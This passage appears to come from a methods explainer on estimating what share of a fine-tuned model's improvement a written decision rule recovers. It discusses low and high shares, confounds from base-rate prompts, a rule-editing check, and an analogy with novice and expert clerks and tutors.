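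A low share can result from the model failing to apply a complete rule. In the lung cancer study, the model scored 38.3% with only the list of scenarios and 59.5% with the full rules, while the program scored 79.9%. Putting these into the formula as P, R and T gives 51%, although the written rules contained everything the program used. The missing half came from the model's failure to apply them. An analyst who gets a low share should therefore have a program or careful clerks apply the rule to a sample of the same cases. If they do much better than the base model, the low share is due to how the model applied the rule.

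A high share can also mislead, because a prompt may help for reasons unrelated to the rule. For example, fine-tuning teaches a model how often the office pays, so a prompt saying only that it pays about 70% of claims might recover part of the gain. The insurer should test that prompt on its own, and should also test a rule written directly from the decision record. If the rule from the record does as well as the one from the fine-tuned model, the insurer didn't need the model to find a rule that good.

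The base model might also reach the right decisions without following the rule, as J-Miner's small reader matched more verdicts while getting more of the signals wrong. The analyst can check this by editing the rule in the prompt. If she changes a 30-day deadline to 45 days, decisions on claims filed between day 31 and day 45 should change and the rest should stay the same.

The formula also works for people, with new clerks in place of the base model and experienced staff in place of the fine-tuned one. The tutoring study gives a rough example. Novices given the experts' own steps scored 0.43 points below the experts, and novices given the extracted steps scored 0.52 points above the first group, so the extracted steps recovered about 120% of the gap. The share can exceed 100% when the people or model used as the standard are inconsistent or leave room for improvement. Here, the uncertainty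 in the tutors' scores is also large enough to account for the excess.
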